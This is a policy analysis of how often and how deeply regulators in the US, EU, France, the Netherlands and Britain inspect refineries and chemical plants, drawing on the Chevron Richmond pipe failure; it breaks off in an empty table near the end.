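According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, federal OSHA did no comprehensive planned inspections of any U.S. refinery in the ten years before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. During those years, a refinery manager could reasonably expect federal inspectors to come only if something went wrong.

In June 2007, OSHA changed its approach and told its offices to inspect every refinery covered by its *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007). The agency explained that refineries had had 36 fatal or catastrophic releases of hazardous chemicals since May 1992, more than the next three industries combined. These releases killed 52 employees and injured 250.

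By the time the programme ended in 2011, OSHA had inspected every refinery under federal jurisdiction except those in the Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with approved safety programmes from planned inspections. This took about four years, after ten years in which the agency had reached no refineries.

Each refinery inspection under the programme took roughly 1,000 hours, about as much time as one federal inspector spends on inspections in a year. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a refinery inspection took about 40 times as many hours as an average OSHA inspection, which implies about 25 hours for an ordinary one. In fiscal 2024 each federal inspector made about 41 inspections on average, or roughly 1,000 hours of work at 25 hours each. The Board also reported that the programme ended partly for lack of resources.

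This helps to explain why an agency under pressure would drop such a programme. A manager who sends an inspector to a refinery gives up about 40 visits to building sites, where OSHA can expect to find unguarded edges and unsafe trenches. Those visits may well prevent more deaths in an ordinary year. The reason to inspect the refinery is that a rare accident there could kill many people at once.

OSHA thought the time was well spent. In slides that PPSA hosts, the agency concluded that refineries were not acting on the findings of their own hazard analyses and audits as quickly as large, sophisticated companies should. Its list of questions also led inspectors to many violations that the list didn't cover. OSHA also credited better training for some of the citations. This is the agency's assessment of its own programme, and it covers what inspectors found rather than what they prevented, which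 is harder to measure.

Refineries continued to have serious accidents. OSHA's 2017 instruction lists cases since 2010 that killed at least 16 workers, seven of them when a heat exchanger burst. The list isn't evidence that the programme failed, because some of the accidents happened outside its reach, such as the Richmond fire, at a refinery that was the responsibility of California's own regulator. Still, OSHA considered the accidents serious enough to bring refineries into its general programme for chemical plants, which uses the narrower and cheaper method.

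The hours also allow a rough answer to how many inspectors the standard would need. Suppose OSHA and the states wanted to visit all 8,970 sites once every three years, which means 2,990 visits a year. If an inspector has 1,000 hours a year for inspections, the staff required depends on the depth of the visit:

- At 50 hours a visit, they would need about 150 inspectors.
- At 1,000 hours a visit, they would need about 2,990, almost five times OSHA's entire federal inspectorate in September 2025.

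The higher figure is too high for a sensible programme because most sites are simpler than a refinery, and some only use ammonia to keep food cold. OSHA assumes that about 2,940 of the sites have a fifth of the paperwork of the rest. If their inspections also took a fifth of the time, the total would fall to about 2,200 inspectors. This total still counts every other site as a refinery. But 50 hours, about the length of California's inspections at Richmond, is clearly too little for the largest plants.

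### Seven inspectors in California

California runs its own workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, so the federal refinery programme didn't add to its staff. At the time of the 2012 fire, Cal/OSHA's process safety unit had seven inspectors and one manager for nearly 1,700 sites, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

Seven inspectors with 1,000 hours each a year could have made 140 visits of 50 hours and reached each site once in twelve years. If each visit had been as thorough as the federal refinery inspections, they could have made seven a year, and visiting every site would have taken more than two centuries. They made three planned visits to Richmond, one of the most dangerous sites on their list, between 2006 and the fire. That was evidently more than its share, so the unit was already targeting its inspections. None of the three visits led to a citation, and the inspectors never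 stayed long enough to follow an engineering decision through several years of records.

The Board's criticism is therefore both that seven people can't cover 1,700 sites and that the inspectors who did reach the refinery lacked the time, technical background and legal powers to do much there. Hiring more people with the same training to make the same kind of visit would have dealt only with the first problem.

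California later began charging refineries a fee to pay for more process safety inspectors. The fee protects the unit from some of the pressure that ended the federal programme, because refinery inspectors are no longer paid from the same funds as other inspectors.

Cal/OSHA as a whole still struggles to make planned inspections. In fiscal 2024 it carried out 6,436 inspections of all kinds, more than its goal of 5,850. But only 24 percent of its safety inspections were planned, compared with 47 percent nationally, according to OSHA's *Appendix D* (2025). State law requires the agency to respond to deaths, injuries and complaints, and OSHA concluded that this prevents it from making planned inspections of high-hazard employers at the national rate. These figures cover every industry, so the process safety unit's share of planned inspections may be higher or lower.

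### The Environmental Protection Agency's sites

The Environmental Protection Agency may inspect a chemical plant that OSHA never visits. The agency's accident prevention programme is meant to protect people who live around a plant, but it requires much the same safety management, and around 6,500 of OSHA's 8,970 sites are also in the programme's database.

In 2009, *EPA Can Improve Implementation of the Risk Management Program*, a report by the agency's inspector general, found that more than 65 percent of all sites in the program had never had an on-site inspection or audit. Inspectors had not visited 296 of the 493 high-risk sites, and a worst-case accident at 151 of those unvisited sites could affect 100,000 people or more.

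The programme had 11,329 sites in March 2025, 312 fewer than three years earlier. The 2009 percentage is too old to apply to them, because inspectors have since had many more years to make first visits. The share of sites never inspected is also a weak measure of coverage. A site counts as inspected even if its only visit was a decade ago. Unless new sites open faster than inspectors reach them, the share falls as a programme ages, even if inspectors make fewer visits each year.

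### The future of the Chemical Safety Board

Much of this history is public because the Chemical Safety Board investigated accidents and examined what regulators had done before them. Closing the Board would remove the body most likely to notice that inspection coverage had collapsed, though it would not directly reduce coverage, since the Board can't inspect plants routinely or fine anyone.

The White House has repeatedly tried to close the Board. Safety+Health's *Trump administration wants to cut OSHA and MSHA budgets* reports that the latest justification is that the Board duplicates other agencies' work. OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency also investigate chemical accidents, but they look for violations by the company and have less reason to ask whether their own inspectors should have come sooner. The inspectors general do examine the agencies, though they usually audit whole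 programmes rather than start from a single accident.

The proposal to eliminate the Chemical Safety Board was already public when a chemical storage tank failed in Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026, killing 11 people (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*). The Board was still operating that November, when it repeated a warning that plants need equipment to shut off leaks remotely. *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) links the lack of such equipment to three disasters in 2019. The Board's recommendations to OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency were still open more than two years after it made them.

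### Whether better targeting makes up for low coverage

People who favour a small office would answer that a regulator needs to visit only the few hundred sites likely to have an accident. If the government can identify those, an average wait of fifteen or thirty years for an inspection doesn't matter much.

OSHA currently chooses chemical plants for planned inspections at random rather than by risk. Under its 2017 instruction, it sorts sites into refrigeration plants, refineries, chemical manufacturers and others, removes those inspected under the programme in the past three years, and puts the rest in random order. Each office then works down its list. Within a group, a plant with several recent leaks has the same chance of a planned visit as one with none. Random order makes it hard to accuse an inspector of picking on a company, and no company can be sure of being left alone. OSHA defines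 planned inspections as ones that use "objective or neutral selection criteria", but a published risk score could also meet that definition.

The best evidence on what such a score could achieve comes from *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), by Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel. They studied an OSHA programme that targeted workplaces with high injury rates and allocated some of its inspections at random, which let them compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that by chance were not inspected. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent.

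They then used machine learning to estimate what would have happened if OSHA had chosen differently. If OSHA had inspected the workplaces where the model predicted that a visit would prevent the most injuries, it would have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. A simpler rule, choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, would have done nearly as well. Either rule would have been worth more than $1 billion to society over the decade they examined.

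This strongly supports targeting in general. In the programme studied, a better list would have done about as much good as doubling the number of inspections, and a list is much cheaper than several hundred more inspectors. However, the gain from the new lists was calculated retrospectively, and OSHA might get less from them in practice.

The study measured injuries, and its method will be hard to apply to major accidents. If 2.4 fewer injuries is a 9 percent reduction, a typical workplace in the study would have had about 27 serious injuries in five years. A model can learn a great deal from thousands of such workplaces. But the entire refining industry had only 36 fatal or catastrophic releases in fifteen years, too few to train a model to predict which refinery will be next, or to show afterwards whether its choices were good. OSHA has acknowledged that ordinary injury rates are no substitute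 for data on major accidents.

A little evidence suggests that cruder methods work for chemical accidents. In the 2009 report, uninspected high-risk sites were more than five times as likely to have an accident as uninspected lower-risk ones. Part of that difference is circular, because a site could be classed as high-risk for having had a significant release in the previous five years. Past accidents still help predict future ones, but not at a plant whose first serious leak is also its worst.

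Any list also depends on the data used to make it. Between 2016 and 2020, an average of 59 percent of workplaces failed to send OSHA legally required injury reports, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). OSHA couldn't tell which employers had to report, so it couldn't follow up with those that hadn't. The inspector general also warned in September 2026 that OSHA might have made nearly 500 inspections of small, low-risk employers that Congress had barred it from inspecting. When OSHA checked 27 of the files, it found that four inspections broke the restriction and blamed coding errors for the other 23. OSHA would need to correct its records before a sophisticated model could help much.

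The administration's 2027 request includes $6.5 million and five staff for AI and data analysis at OSHA, partly to direct its resources better. Suppose this doubled the benefit of every planned inspection, as better targeting did in Johnson, Levine and Toffel's calculation. The 4,400 to 6,600 planned inspections that OSHA expects in 2027 would then prevent as much harm as 8,800 to 13,200 ordinary ones. OSHA made 17,170 planned inspections in 2024, so even very successful targeting would not make up for the fall in their number, at least if the doubling is measured against how OSHA chose sites in 2024.

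Targeting looks more promising for chemical plants if the government uses it to choose which sites get a deep inspection. Giving each of the 493 sites on the 2009 high-risk list 1,000 hours of inspection every three years would take about 164 inspectors, roughly a quarter of the federal inspectors OSHA had in September 2025. Most of the sites would probably need less time than a refinery. Such a programme is feasible, unlike deep inspection of every site, but it would need inspectors with specialist training who are not called away to accidents and complaints. The remaining sites would also need lighter inspections, if only to find out which of them belong on the list.

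## How often European inspectors visit and how deeply they look

Article 20 of the Seveso III Directive sets a standard of one visit a year for upper-tier sites and one every three years for lower-tier sites. This gives authorities in the European Union much less freedom than OSHA, which can leave a refinery unvisited for years without breaking any rule.

An authority that wants other intervals must first appraise the sites' hazards, considering at least how badly an accident could harm people and the environment and how well each site has complied with the directive. Article 20 sets no upper limit on the resulting intervals.

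Besides making scheduled visits, authorities must investigate serious complaints, accidents and near misses as soon as possible. After each inspection they have four months to tell the company what they concluded and what it must do. If they found an important breach, they have to inspect again within six months. Thorough inspections therefore create more work, and an authority with only enough staff for its scheduled visits will fall behind whenever it finds many important breaches.

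Article 20 leaves each country to decide how many inspectors should visit, how long they should stay and what they should know.

### Reported coverage

Member states report on their inspections every four years. The European Commission's latest summary, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), covers 2019 to 2022. The directive applied to 11,059 sites in 2022, about a third of them in Germany. Authorities inspected 65 percent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69 percent in the previous period. They inspected 86 percent of lower-tier sites at least once every three years; the Commission gives an earlier figure of 65 percent.

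European inspectors visit sites far more often than American inspectors do. About 43 percent of the European sites are upper-tier, so the percentages imply at least 4,900 visits a year, or one for every 2.3 sites. In the United States, a generous estimate for sites under OSHA's process safety standard was one inspection a year for every fifteen sites. Even if the European figures were double the true number, European inspectors would still visit about three times as often.

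According to the European Commission, authorities set the inspection intervals for the other 35 percent of upper-tier sites by appraisal, which the directive allows. Some countries counted the same site under both headings, so the share of sites with intervals set by appraisal may be higher. Several countries said they inspected less often because of the pandemic.

The reported improvement at lower-tier sites is doubtful, because coverage fell if the 2021 figures are right. In its previous review, published that year, the European Commission counted 6,140 of 6,686 lower-tier sites as inspected every three years, which is 92 percent rather than 65. Those figures included Britain, but leaving it out can't explain the difference. Britain had about 940 sites across both tiers, and even if all of them had been lower-tier sites with regular inspections, the other 27 countries would still have reached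 90 percent.

The authorities reported all these numbers about their own work. On a form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 December 2014* (2014), they gave the number of sites "subject to" visits every year or every three years. A country could take that number from its schedule, even if its inspectors hadn't kept to it. The Commission treats the reported visits as inspections that took place, but some may only have been planned, especially in 2020.

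The next set of figures should be better in this respect. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/113 of 23 January 2025* requires countries to report, by 30 September 2027, how many sites were due for an inspection and didn't get one in each year from 2023 to 2026. A country that uses an appraisal will still decide for itself which sites were due.

### What an appraisal can mean in practice

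Croatia sets the inspection intervals for all 35 of its upper-tier sites by appraising their risk. Inspectors plan to visit the riskiest sites every year and the least risky every three years. They inspected 9 upper-tier sites in 2019, 16 in 2020, 13 in 2021 and 20 in 2022, according to Croatia's completed copy of the form, the European Commission's *Provedbena odluka Komisije* (2014).

That makes 58 inspections in four years, compared with 140 if inspectors had visited every site yearly. On average, they visited each site about once every two years and five months. This may be lawful, and it is close to what advocates of a small, well-targeted office recommend. Whether it is safe depends on how good the risk ranking is, which the inspection counts don't measure.

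Enforcement figures don't help much either. Croatia reported no operating bans or other coercive measures in the four years, which could mean that its plants were well run or that its inspectors were lenient. Across the EU, countries reported 8,207 coercive measures between 2015 and 2018, and the Netherlands and Romania accounted for 7,609 of them. Authorities in those two countries probably count as coercive measures what others would call warnings, or their inspectors look harder. Their plants are unlikely to have been so much worse than those everywhere else.

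Operating bans are easier to compare because the directive requires them wherever a company's safety measures are seriously deficient. Nine countries banned 67 sites from operating between 2019 and 2022, or 0.6 percent of all sites.

### Staff and hours in the Netherlands and France

Neither the old form nor the new one covers how many inspectors a country has, how long they spend at a site or what training they have. If each inspector has 150 inspection days a year, about 160 inspectors could make all 4,900 visits if these were light ones of 5 inspector-days. Deep visits of 20 inspector-days would take about 650 inspectors, but the coverage reported to the Commission would be the same.

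The Commission's review mentions staffing only in connection with emergency plans for the areas around upper-tier sites. Authorities had not tested 21 percent of these plans in the previous three years. Countries mostly blamed the pandemic, but some also cited a lack of staff and money.

Dutch inspectors visited 393 of the country's 417 Seveso companies in 2024, or 94 percent, according to *Staat van de veiligheid Seveso-bedrijven 2024*, the annual Dutch safety report. They made 429 planned and 20 unplanned inspections and found 909 violations, ten of them in category 1, the most serious. That is about two violations per inspection, compared with 11.2 in the American refinery programme. The Dutch inspectors may have looked less closely, but companies that expect a visit nearly every year should also have fewer violations to find.

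Several Dutch authorities inspect Seveso companies together, and the labour inspectorate aims to take part in more than 90 percent of these joint inspections (Nederlandse Arbeidsinspectie, 2025). Joint inspections bring more kinds of expertise to the site, which a count of inspections doesn't measure.

The French environment ministry's *Bilan de l'action de l'inspection des installations classées* (2025) lists 1,299 Seveso sites and 24,514 inspection visits in 2024. The visits cover every kind of site that needs an environmental permit, including quarries and pig farms. A question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, put the inspectorate at about 1,600 people. If that was still roughly right in 2024, each inspector made about 15 visits that year, compared with about 41 a year for a federal OSHA inspector.

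A French inspector who did only visits for 200 working days a year could therefore spend 13 days on each. The real average must be well below that, because inspectors also process permit applications, draft operating conditions and pursue companies that break them.

Comparing the number of inspectors with the number of Seveso sites can make an authority look much better staffed than it is. DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2026), a regional environment directorate, has 17 inspectors for industrial sites in Drôme and Ardèche, two departments south of Lyon. Drôme has 15 Seveso sites and Ardèche has 4, so there is nearly one inspector per site. But the two departments also have 93 quarries and 110 installations under the EU's industrial emissions law. The 17 inspectors made 341 inspections of industrial sites in 2025, about 20 each, according to the directorate's figures for each department. Similarly,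 DREAL Pays de la Loire (2026) has 85 inspectors and only 52 Seveso sites, but its region has 3,700 sites that need a permit or registration.

After a fire at the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen in September 2019, the French government promised to increase inspections by 50 percent by the end of the presidential term. It hired only about 50 more inspectors, an increase of roughly 3 percent. To keep the promise with so few new staff, inspectors would have had to cut the time for each inspection by about a third or drop other work. According to a budget amendment in the Assemblée nationale, unions complained that inspections had become shorter.

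The unions and politicians who make this case want a larger inspectorate, and some of their comparisons exaggerate. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale by the opposition party La France insoumise compared the 50 new inspectors with about 3,300 people, a figure that includes everyone who works on risk prevention, not just inspectors. But France's national audit court also judged the inspectorate's resources insufficient for its growing duties. If a government promises more inspections but hires few inspectors, the inspections will probably be shorter.

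In 2025, inspectors in Normandy, the region that includes Rouen, ran a campaign dedicated to safety barriers, the devices and procedures that should stop a fault from becoming a major accident. Earlier inspections and reviews of companies' hazard studies had given them doubts about these barriers but had not shown how sites compared. In the campaign, they examined whether barriers were effective, independent, fast enough, testable and properly maintained. DREAL Normandie's *Bilan de l'action de contrôle sur les mesures de maîtrise des risques* describes wide differences between sites.

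### British refineries and offshore platforms

Britain has left the EU, but its rules for hazardous sites grew out of the Seveso directives. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), in which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) compared American inspections with British ones, gives a figure, now old, for how long a British inspection takes. The Commission's statistics don't include inspection time.

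At the time, HSE made detailed planned inspections of each of Britain's nine refineries every year, spending 80 to 150 days on each. The teams combined regulatory inspectors with specialists in process safety, mechanical engineering, electrical equipment and instruments, and human factors.

The CSB did not say whether the 80 to 150 "days" a year at each refinery were inspector-days or days with a whole team on site. Inspector-days is the more plausible reading, and it gives a total of 720 to 1,350 inspector-days a year for the nine refineries. If a team of five had spent 80 to 150 days at each, the total would have been 3,600 to 6,750. The CSB counted 105 British inspectors for high-hazard sites. If each had 150 inspection days a year, they would have spent between 23 and 43 percent of their inspection time on nine refineries, when Britain had roughly 950 major-hazard sites to inspect.

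The figure of 105 is uncertain because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, in its 2014 report, gave almost the same number for the inspectors of Britain's offshore installations. The two groups may have been similar in size, or the Board may have confused them. The Board also counted 1,381 front-line HSE inspectors as of June 2012, but most British workplaces they might visit are not major-hazard sites.

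If the 80 to 150 days are inspector-days of eight hours, a British refinery received 640 to 1,200 hours of inspection every year. The American refinery programme spent about as long on each refinery, but only once in roughly four years. California's three planned inspections at Richmond between 2006 and the 2012 fire took about 19 inspector-days in total.

Inspectors visited other British sites much less often. HSE committed to inspecting all major-hazard sites only once every five years, which is longer than the standard interval in Article 20 even for lower-tier sites. Another country's regulator could therefore report better coverage than Britain's and still know much less about its refineries.

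Much of the offshore work happens before anyone visits. HSE takes 100 to 300 hours, or roughly 13 to 38 working days, to assess a typical new safety case. It aimed to assess 100 offshore safety cases for 2013 and 2014. If all of them had been new, they would have taken 10,000 to 30,000 hours, or a year's inspection time for 10 to 30 people at 1,000 hours each.

Inspections are still needed on top of those hours. When HSE assesses the equivalent report for an onshore site, it accepts the company's factual information as true and judges whether the arguments meet the regulations. Inspectors then have to check the information at the plant.

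### What the British standard would take in America

California had 14 refineries and seven process safety inspectors around the time of the Richmond fire. The table applies the British benchmark to those refineries and to the 144 that the US Energy Information Administration counted nationally in 2007. It assumes that the benchmark is in inspector-days and that each inspector has 150 inspection days a year. The 150 days is generous, since the 1,000 hours assumed earlier for American inspectors come to only 125 days.

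| Refineries inspected every year | Inspector-days needed | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's 14, at 80 days each | 1,120 | 8 |
| California's 14, at 150 days each | 2,100 | 14 |
| All 144 in the country, at 80 days each | 11,520 | 77 |
| All 144 in the country, at 150 days each | 21,600 | 144 |

California's seven inspectors could supply 1,050 inspector-days, just short of the lowest British figure even if they had spent them all at refineries. But the state would have needed only one to seven more inspectors to bring its refineries within the British range. Nationally, even the higher figure of 144 inspectors is less than a quarter of the 629 OSHA had in September 2025. The government could inspect every refinery as deeply as Britain does, as long as it didn't try to do the same for every warehouse with an ammonia tank.

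Finding the right specialists would be harder. If the five kinds of inspector on a British team share the days equally, each refinery needs 16 to 30 days a year from a process safety specialist. California's 14 refineries would need 224 to 420 days. The state had one chemical engineer among its inspectors, who could have worked 150 of those days, enough for five to nine refineries. Covering all 14 would have taken two or three people with that background, as well as the other four kinds of inspector.

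California's record is also a reason to treat reported coverage with caution. The CSB surveyed state programmes for its 2007 report and recorded that California inspected every refinery annually. The CSB's later investigation found only those three planned process safety inspections at Richmond in more than six years.

Contra Costa County, which includes Richmond, shared responsibility for the refinery with the state. Its five engineers inspected 48 plants about once every three years, or 16 a year. With 150 inspection days each, they could have spent up to 47 inspector-days on each inspection, several times as long as the state's visits to Richmond. Yet the county didn't know about Chevron's 2009 memo on sulfidation, and even engineers with enough time have to know which documents to ask for.

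## What an inspector must know to judge management

Knowing which documents to ask for is a skill that an engineering degree doesn't teach. To judge how a company manages a hazard, inspectors have to understand the hazard, know how to audit, understand how organisations make decisions, and have enough authority to challenge senior managers. Few people have all four, and an inspector who lacks one may not realise it.

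### The parts of an inspector's competence

Engineering knowledge lets an inspector notice what a company has left out. A hazard analysis lists the causes of accidents that its team thought of, and a reader who knows of no others will think it complete. The CSB's *Recommendation Response Evaluation* (2017) explains that Chevron's own teams identified types of damage such as sulfidation only if a member happened to know about them. An inspector who knew nothing about corrosion would not have noticed when a team left sulfidation out.

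An inspector who knows how to audit can learn about a whole system from a small sample. OSHA's 1992 instruction to its inspectors illustrates this with a single valve. A maintenance worker finds that the valve no longer meets the applicable code, and nobody makes that type any more. The plant has to choose a different type, so it must review the change. Operators may have to follow different steps with the new valve, in which case they need new procedures and training. To fit the valve, the plant must shut down part of the process and braze some of the pipes, which requires a hot work permit and a safety review before start-up. Afterwards the plant has to update its technical records and maintenance procedures.

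According to OSHA, this one valve can affect 11 of the standard's 14 elements. The inspector checks a sample of them, always including the operating procedures, the hazard analysis and the training. Suppose the records list every operator as trained on the new valve, but two operators on the night shift have never heard of it. Discovering this takes no knowledge of valve design, and it gives the inspector reason to doubt the plant's other training records.

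Knowledge of organisations helps an inspector understand why competent people fail to act on what they know. Pay is one reason, so an inspector can ask what a refinery manager's bonus depends on. BP's injury figures were reportedly the best on record around the time of the Texas City explosion. The independent panel that later examined its refineries recommended tying a significant part of line managers' pay to process safety goals.

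The power to stop work is another example. A policy may allow any employee to halt an unsafe job, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2017) lists reluctance to use this power among the problems at Richmond. To find such reluctance, an inspector has to ask who last stopped a job and how their manager reacted. According to the CSB, Australia's offshore regulator covers such matters in "themed audits", which pursue one organisational issue through a line of questions, and makes separate visits to check the controls on an installation.

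Finally, an inspector needs authority with the people who control the money. Under OSHA's 1992 method, the opening meeting includes, where appropriate, the safety director, the process safety manager or someone else who can explain the company's programme. That person may describe a decision accurately but have had no power to change it. To test the decision, the inspector has to question whoever made it and be able to insist on an answer.

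Part of that authority comes from the law, which lets a regulator in a safety case regime reject the company's case and require further measures. The rest depends on whether managers take the inspector seriously. A literature review that the Board cites found that some British companies valued having an outsider regularly ask whether they had done all they could. Managers are unlikely to value this from an inspector who can't understand their reply.

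### OSHA's program-quality-verification inspection

OSHA's original method for enforcing the process safety management standard had three steps. Inspectors first checked whether the company had a written programme for each element of the standard. They then compared the quality of its procedures with acceptable industry practice. Lastly, they used records, interviews with employees at different levels, and their own observations of the plant to verify that people carried out the programme.

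A large plant has too many processes for inspectors to verify them all, so the team leader chose one or more. OSHA told leaders to consider factors including the unit's age, its chemicals, its past incidents, current maintenance work and the views of the employees' representative. It didn't say how to weigh an old unit with a clean record against a newer one that had leaked twice. If the leader chose poorly, the team could thoroughly inspect the wrong part of the plant.

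Inspectors had a list of yes-or-no questions for each element, and any "no" would normally lead to a citation. This works well for hot work permits, which authorise welding and cutting near a hazardous process. The 20 questions about them include whether the permit gives the date, names the object to be welded and identifies cracks through which sparks could fall. Inspectors can use the same questions while watching a welding job.

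The list for reviews of changes has only 12 questions. Nine concern records, and for six of those the inspector checks whether a written procedure exists and covers the topics that the standard requires. For example, the inspector asks whether the procedure ensures that the company addresses how a change affects safety before making the change. No question covers whether the company's conclusion about that effect was right.

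The other three questions don't test the engineering either. One asks the inspector to check new or recently modified equipment for evidence that the company followed its procedure. The other two are for interviews with operators, maintenance workers and contractors. OSHA included no interview question for the engineers who write the technical justification, though its list on equipment maintenance does include questions for engineers. An inspector could therefore answer "yes" to 12 questions about a review whose engineering was wrong.

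The comparison with industry practice doesn't help much here either. OSHA gave inspectors a second standard for judging hot work, a detailed rule on fire prevention, but for reviews of changes it listed only the requirement itself and some further reading.

OSHA evidently knew that the lists were not enough. It also told inspectors to ask open-ended questions about why the company had made its decisions and set its priorities. It required team leaders to have worked in the chemical industry, inspected it or investigated its accidents. That experience can help an inspector recognise a weak answer.

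### The British assessment of safety reports

An OSHA inspector starts from a list of duties, while a British assessor starts from the company's own argument that its site is safe. Companies with the most hazardous onshore sites submit this argument as a safety report under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, Britain's version of the Seveso rules. Officials assess the reports using a manual of internal guidance, which HSE publishes and describes in its *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators*.

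HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)* sets out three levels of guidance for the assessment, from general principles, through criteria for judging a report's contents, to detailed guidance on particular technical subjects. Under HSE's *Technical Assessment Criteria*, a report should clearly link each major accident hazard to the measures against it and demonstrate how those measures will prevent foreseeable failures that could lead to a major accident. Design, construction, operation, maintenance and modification each have their own criteria.

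These criteria require more than OSHA's questions about changes, because a company has to show that its measures will work. But an assessor still has to decide which failures are foreseeable. An assessor who knows refineries will expect a report on a hot pipe carrying sulfur compounds to deal with sulfidation. One who doesn't could pass a report that omits it, because the report has a measure against every hazard it mentions.

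Assessors also judge whether the company has reduced risk to as low as reasonably practicable. They consider whether it could remove the hazard, whether it has chosen inherently safer designs and whether it follows good practice. Where the industry has not yet established good practice, assessors have to decide for themselves which further measures are justified.

The authority developed separate criteria for judging management. Snowball, an HSE official who described how it did so, regarded the formal safety management system as only one part of a company's management arrangements, which also reflect its philosophy and safety culture. A written report is poor evidence of safety culture because any company can describe a good culture.

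Ireland's regulator, the HSA, works in a similar way. *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) divides the examination into five parts: site description, safety policy and management system, accident prediction, technical measures and emergency response. Inspectors accept a report that meets the criteria. If it doesn't, they must decide whether to ask for more information or whether it is so seriously deficient that the company must write a new one.

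Assessing a company's report is partly a way to decide where inspectors should look. British assessors take the facts in a report at face value, so assessment can't reveal that a pipe is thinner than the company believes. But HSE uses the weaknesses they find to plan its interventions at the site, so a mechanical engineer can ask about a vague passage on corrosion at the next visit. The company then has to defend its argument in person to someone who has already read it closely.

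### The aviation scale

SM ICG's four grades (present, suitable, operating and effective) apply to airlines and other aviation companies, and many regulators have adopted them. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, did so in its *Safety management system (SMS) evaluation tool and guidance*. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the European agency's version as a model of how mature a company's safety management has become, rather than a series of compliance tests.

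The tool lists what an inspector might look for in each feature of a safety management system. SM ICG warns that these are suggestions, not a checklist, and that some won't apply to a given company, so the inspector has to decide which ones matter. A grade of "suitable" can also become outdated, because a process that suited an airline with 5 aircraft may not suit the same airline with 50.

The scale still favours companies that write things down. SM ICG doesn't allow inspectors to grade a process as operating or effective unless the company has documented it. A small charter airline whose pilots and mechanics talk through every change, but keep no written procedure, can't earn even the lowest grade. SM ICG requires documentation because it makes results consistent and repeatable. The requirement is sensible for a company with high staff turnover, but an inspector may have to mark down an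 arrangement that works.

SM ICG also advises against turning the grades into a score, because scores could encourage behaviour that harms safety culture. It says an authority that does use a score should never pass or fail a company on it. It also recommends that a team do the evaluation, so that the result depends less on one person's interpretation.

SM ICG has also developed a test for inspectors. Its *Guide to the Safety Management System Inspector Competency Assessment Tool* (2024) treats risk management and "systems thinking" as the most important competencies for this work. Systems thinking means understanding how the parts of a company's management systems interact and affect safety. An inspector who has it can, for example, judge whether those systems suit the size and complexity of the operation.

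An experienced inspector watches the trainee evaluate a real company and notes which expected behaviours are missing or unsatisfactory. The tool converts these notes into ratings from 1 to 5, where 2 is borderline. To pass, a trainee needs an overall rating of at least 2 in both competencies, with no more than a fifth of the behaviours in either rated 2 or lower.

This test is better evidence of skill than a course certificate, because the trainee has to interview real managers and examine real records. But another inspector decides who passes, so a whole authority could share a weakness and pass everyone. The test also leaves out technical knowledge of aircraft and operations, because SM ICG expects authorities to examine the competencies common to all inspectors in other ways.

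### How Chevron left the pipe in service

The pipe that burst at Richmond carried light gas oil from a distillation column to pumps and then to heat exchangers. In 2002 a Chevron inspector made an extra check and found that a 52-inch section upstream of the pumps had lost about a third of its wall. The inspector recommended replacing roughly 700 feet of carbon steel piping, on both sides of the pumps, with a more resistant steel at the next major shutdown, in 2007. Managers praised the discovery as "a save", according to the CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013).

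Chevron opened a review of the change in 2006, but the team planning the shutdown had cut the work. The review described the problem as affecting the existing line, which was carbon steel running hot enough for sulfidation, but authorised new pipe only between the pumps and a heat exchanger. Chevron fitted the better steel there in 2007 and left the 52-inch section in place.

The planners based their decision on a list of criteria for approving work and on their database, which showed that the pipe upstream of the pumps was thick enough to last until the next shutdown. But according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, the database held readings only from regular measuring points. These were on fittings that contained more silicon and therefore corroded more slowly than the 52-inch section. Under Chevron's guidelines, the reading from the inspector's extra check went into a file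 of notes, so it never entered the database.

Chevron's planning rules required hard data to justify work during a shutdown, including inspections meant to collect that data. The company's specialists recommended more inspection or better steel at least six times in the ten years before the fire. In 2011 the planners again refused to replace the section.

### What three kinds of inspection would have found

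No regulator examined the 2006 review before the fire as closely as the Board did afterwards, so any claim about what an inspection would have found is partly inference.

Chevron's form would almost certainly have passed a document check, because it described the change, gave a technical reason and named a suitable steel. An attentive reader might have noticed that the description seemed to cover the whole line while the authorisation covered only part of it. Seeing that mismatch takes no engineering knowledge, but a generalist could easily have taken it for loose wording.

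An inspector checking compliance at the plant would have found the new steel exactly where the review had authorised it, and would probably have approved that too. There is good evidence for this, because California's regulator inspected the refinery after the fire, when everyone knew which pipe had failed, and still didn't cite Chevron for narrowing the review.

The 52-inch section was not too thin in 2002 either. In its refinery programme, OSHA counted a pipe as deficient if its wall was thinner than the thickness at which the company should retire it. This section had about 0.22 inches left, above the 0.13 inches at which Chevron should have been alerted.

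A persistent auditor might have got further by following a different recommendation through. In February 2006 a team of Chevron specialists had warned that parts of the line with little silicon could corrode faster than the rest, and recommended monitoring the whole line. Chevron fitted monitors to only a small part of it, which didn't include the 52-inch section. The monitors' readings proved unreliable, but Chevron never carried out a full manual inspection instead. An auditor could have found the gap in monitoring by comparing the recommendation with what Chevron installed, but would have needed an engineer to explain why the unmonitored part mattered.

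An expert could have challenged the decision itself by asking why the new steel stopped at the pumps and where the thickness readings came from. Even with the right reading, a simple calculation would have been reassuring. The table shows how long the section would have taken to thin from its 2002 thickness to the alert level, based on the Board's measurements and assuming a constant rate in each period.

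| Period | Wall lost (inches) | Average loss per year (inches) | Years from 2002 to the alert level at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
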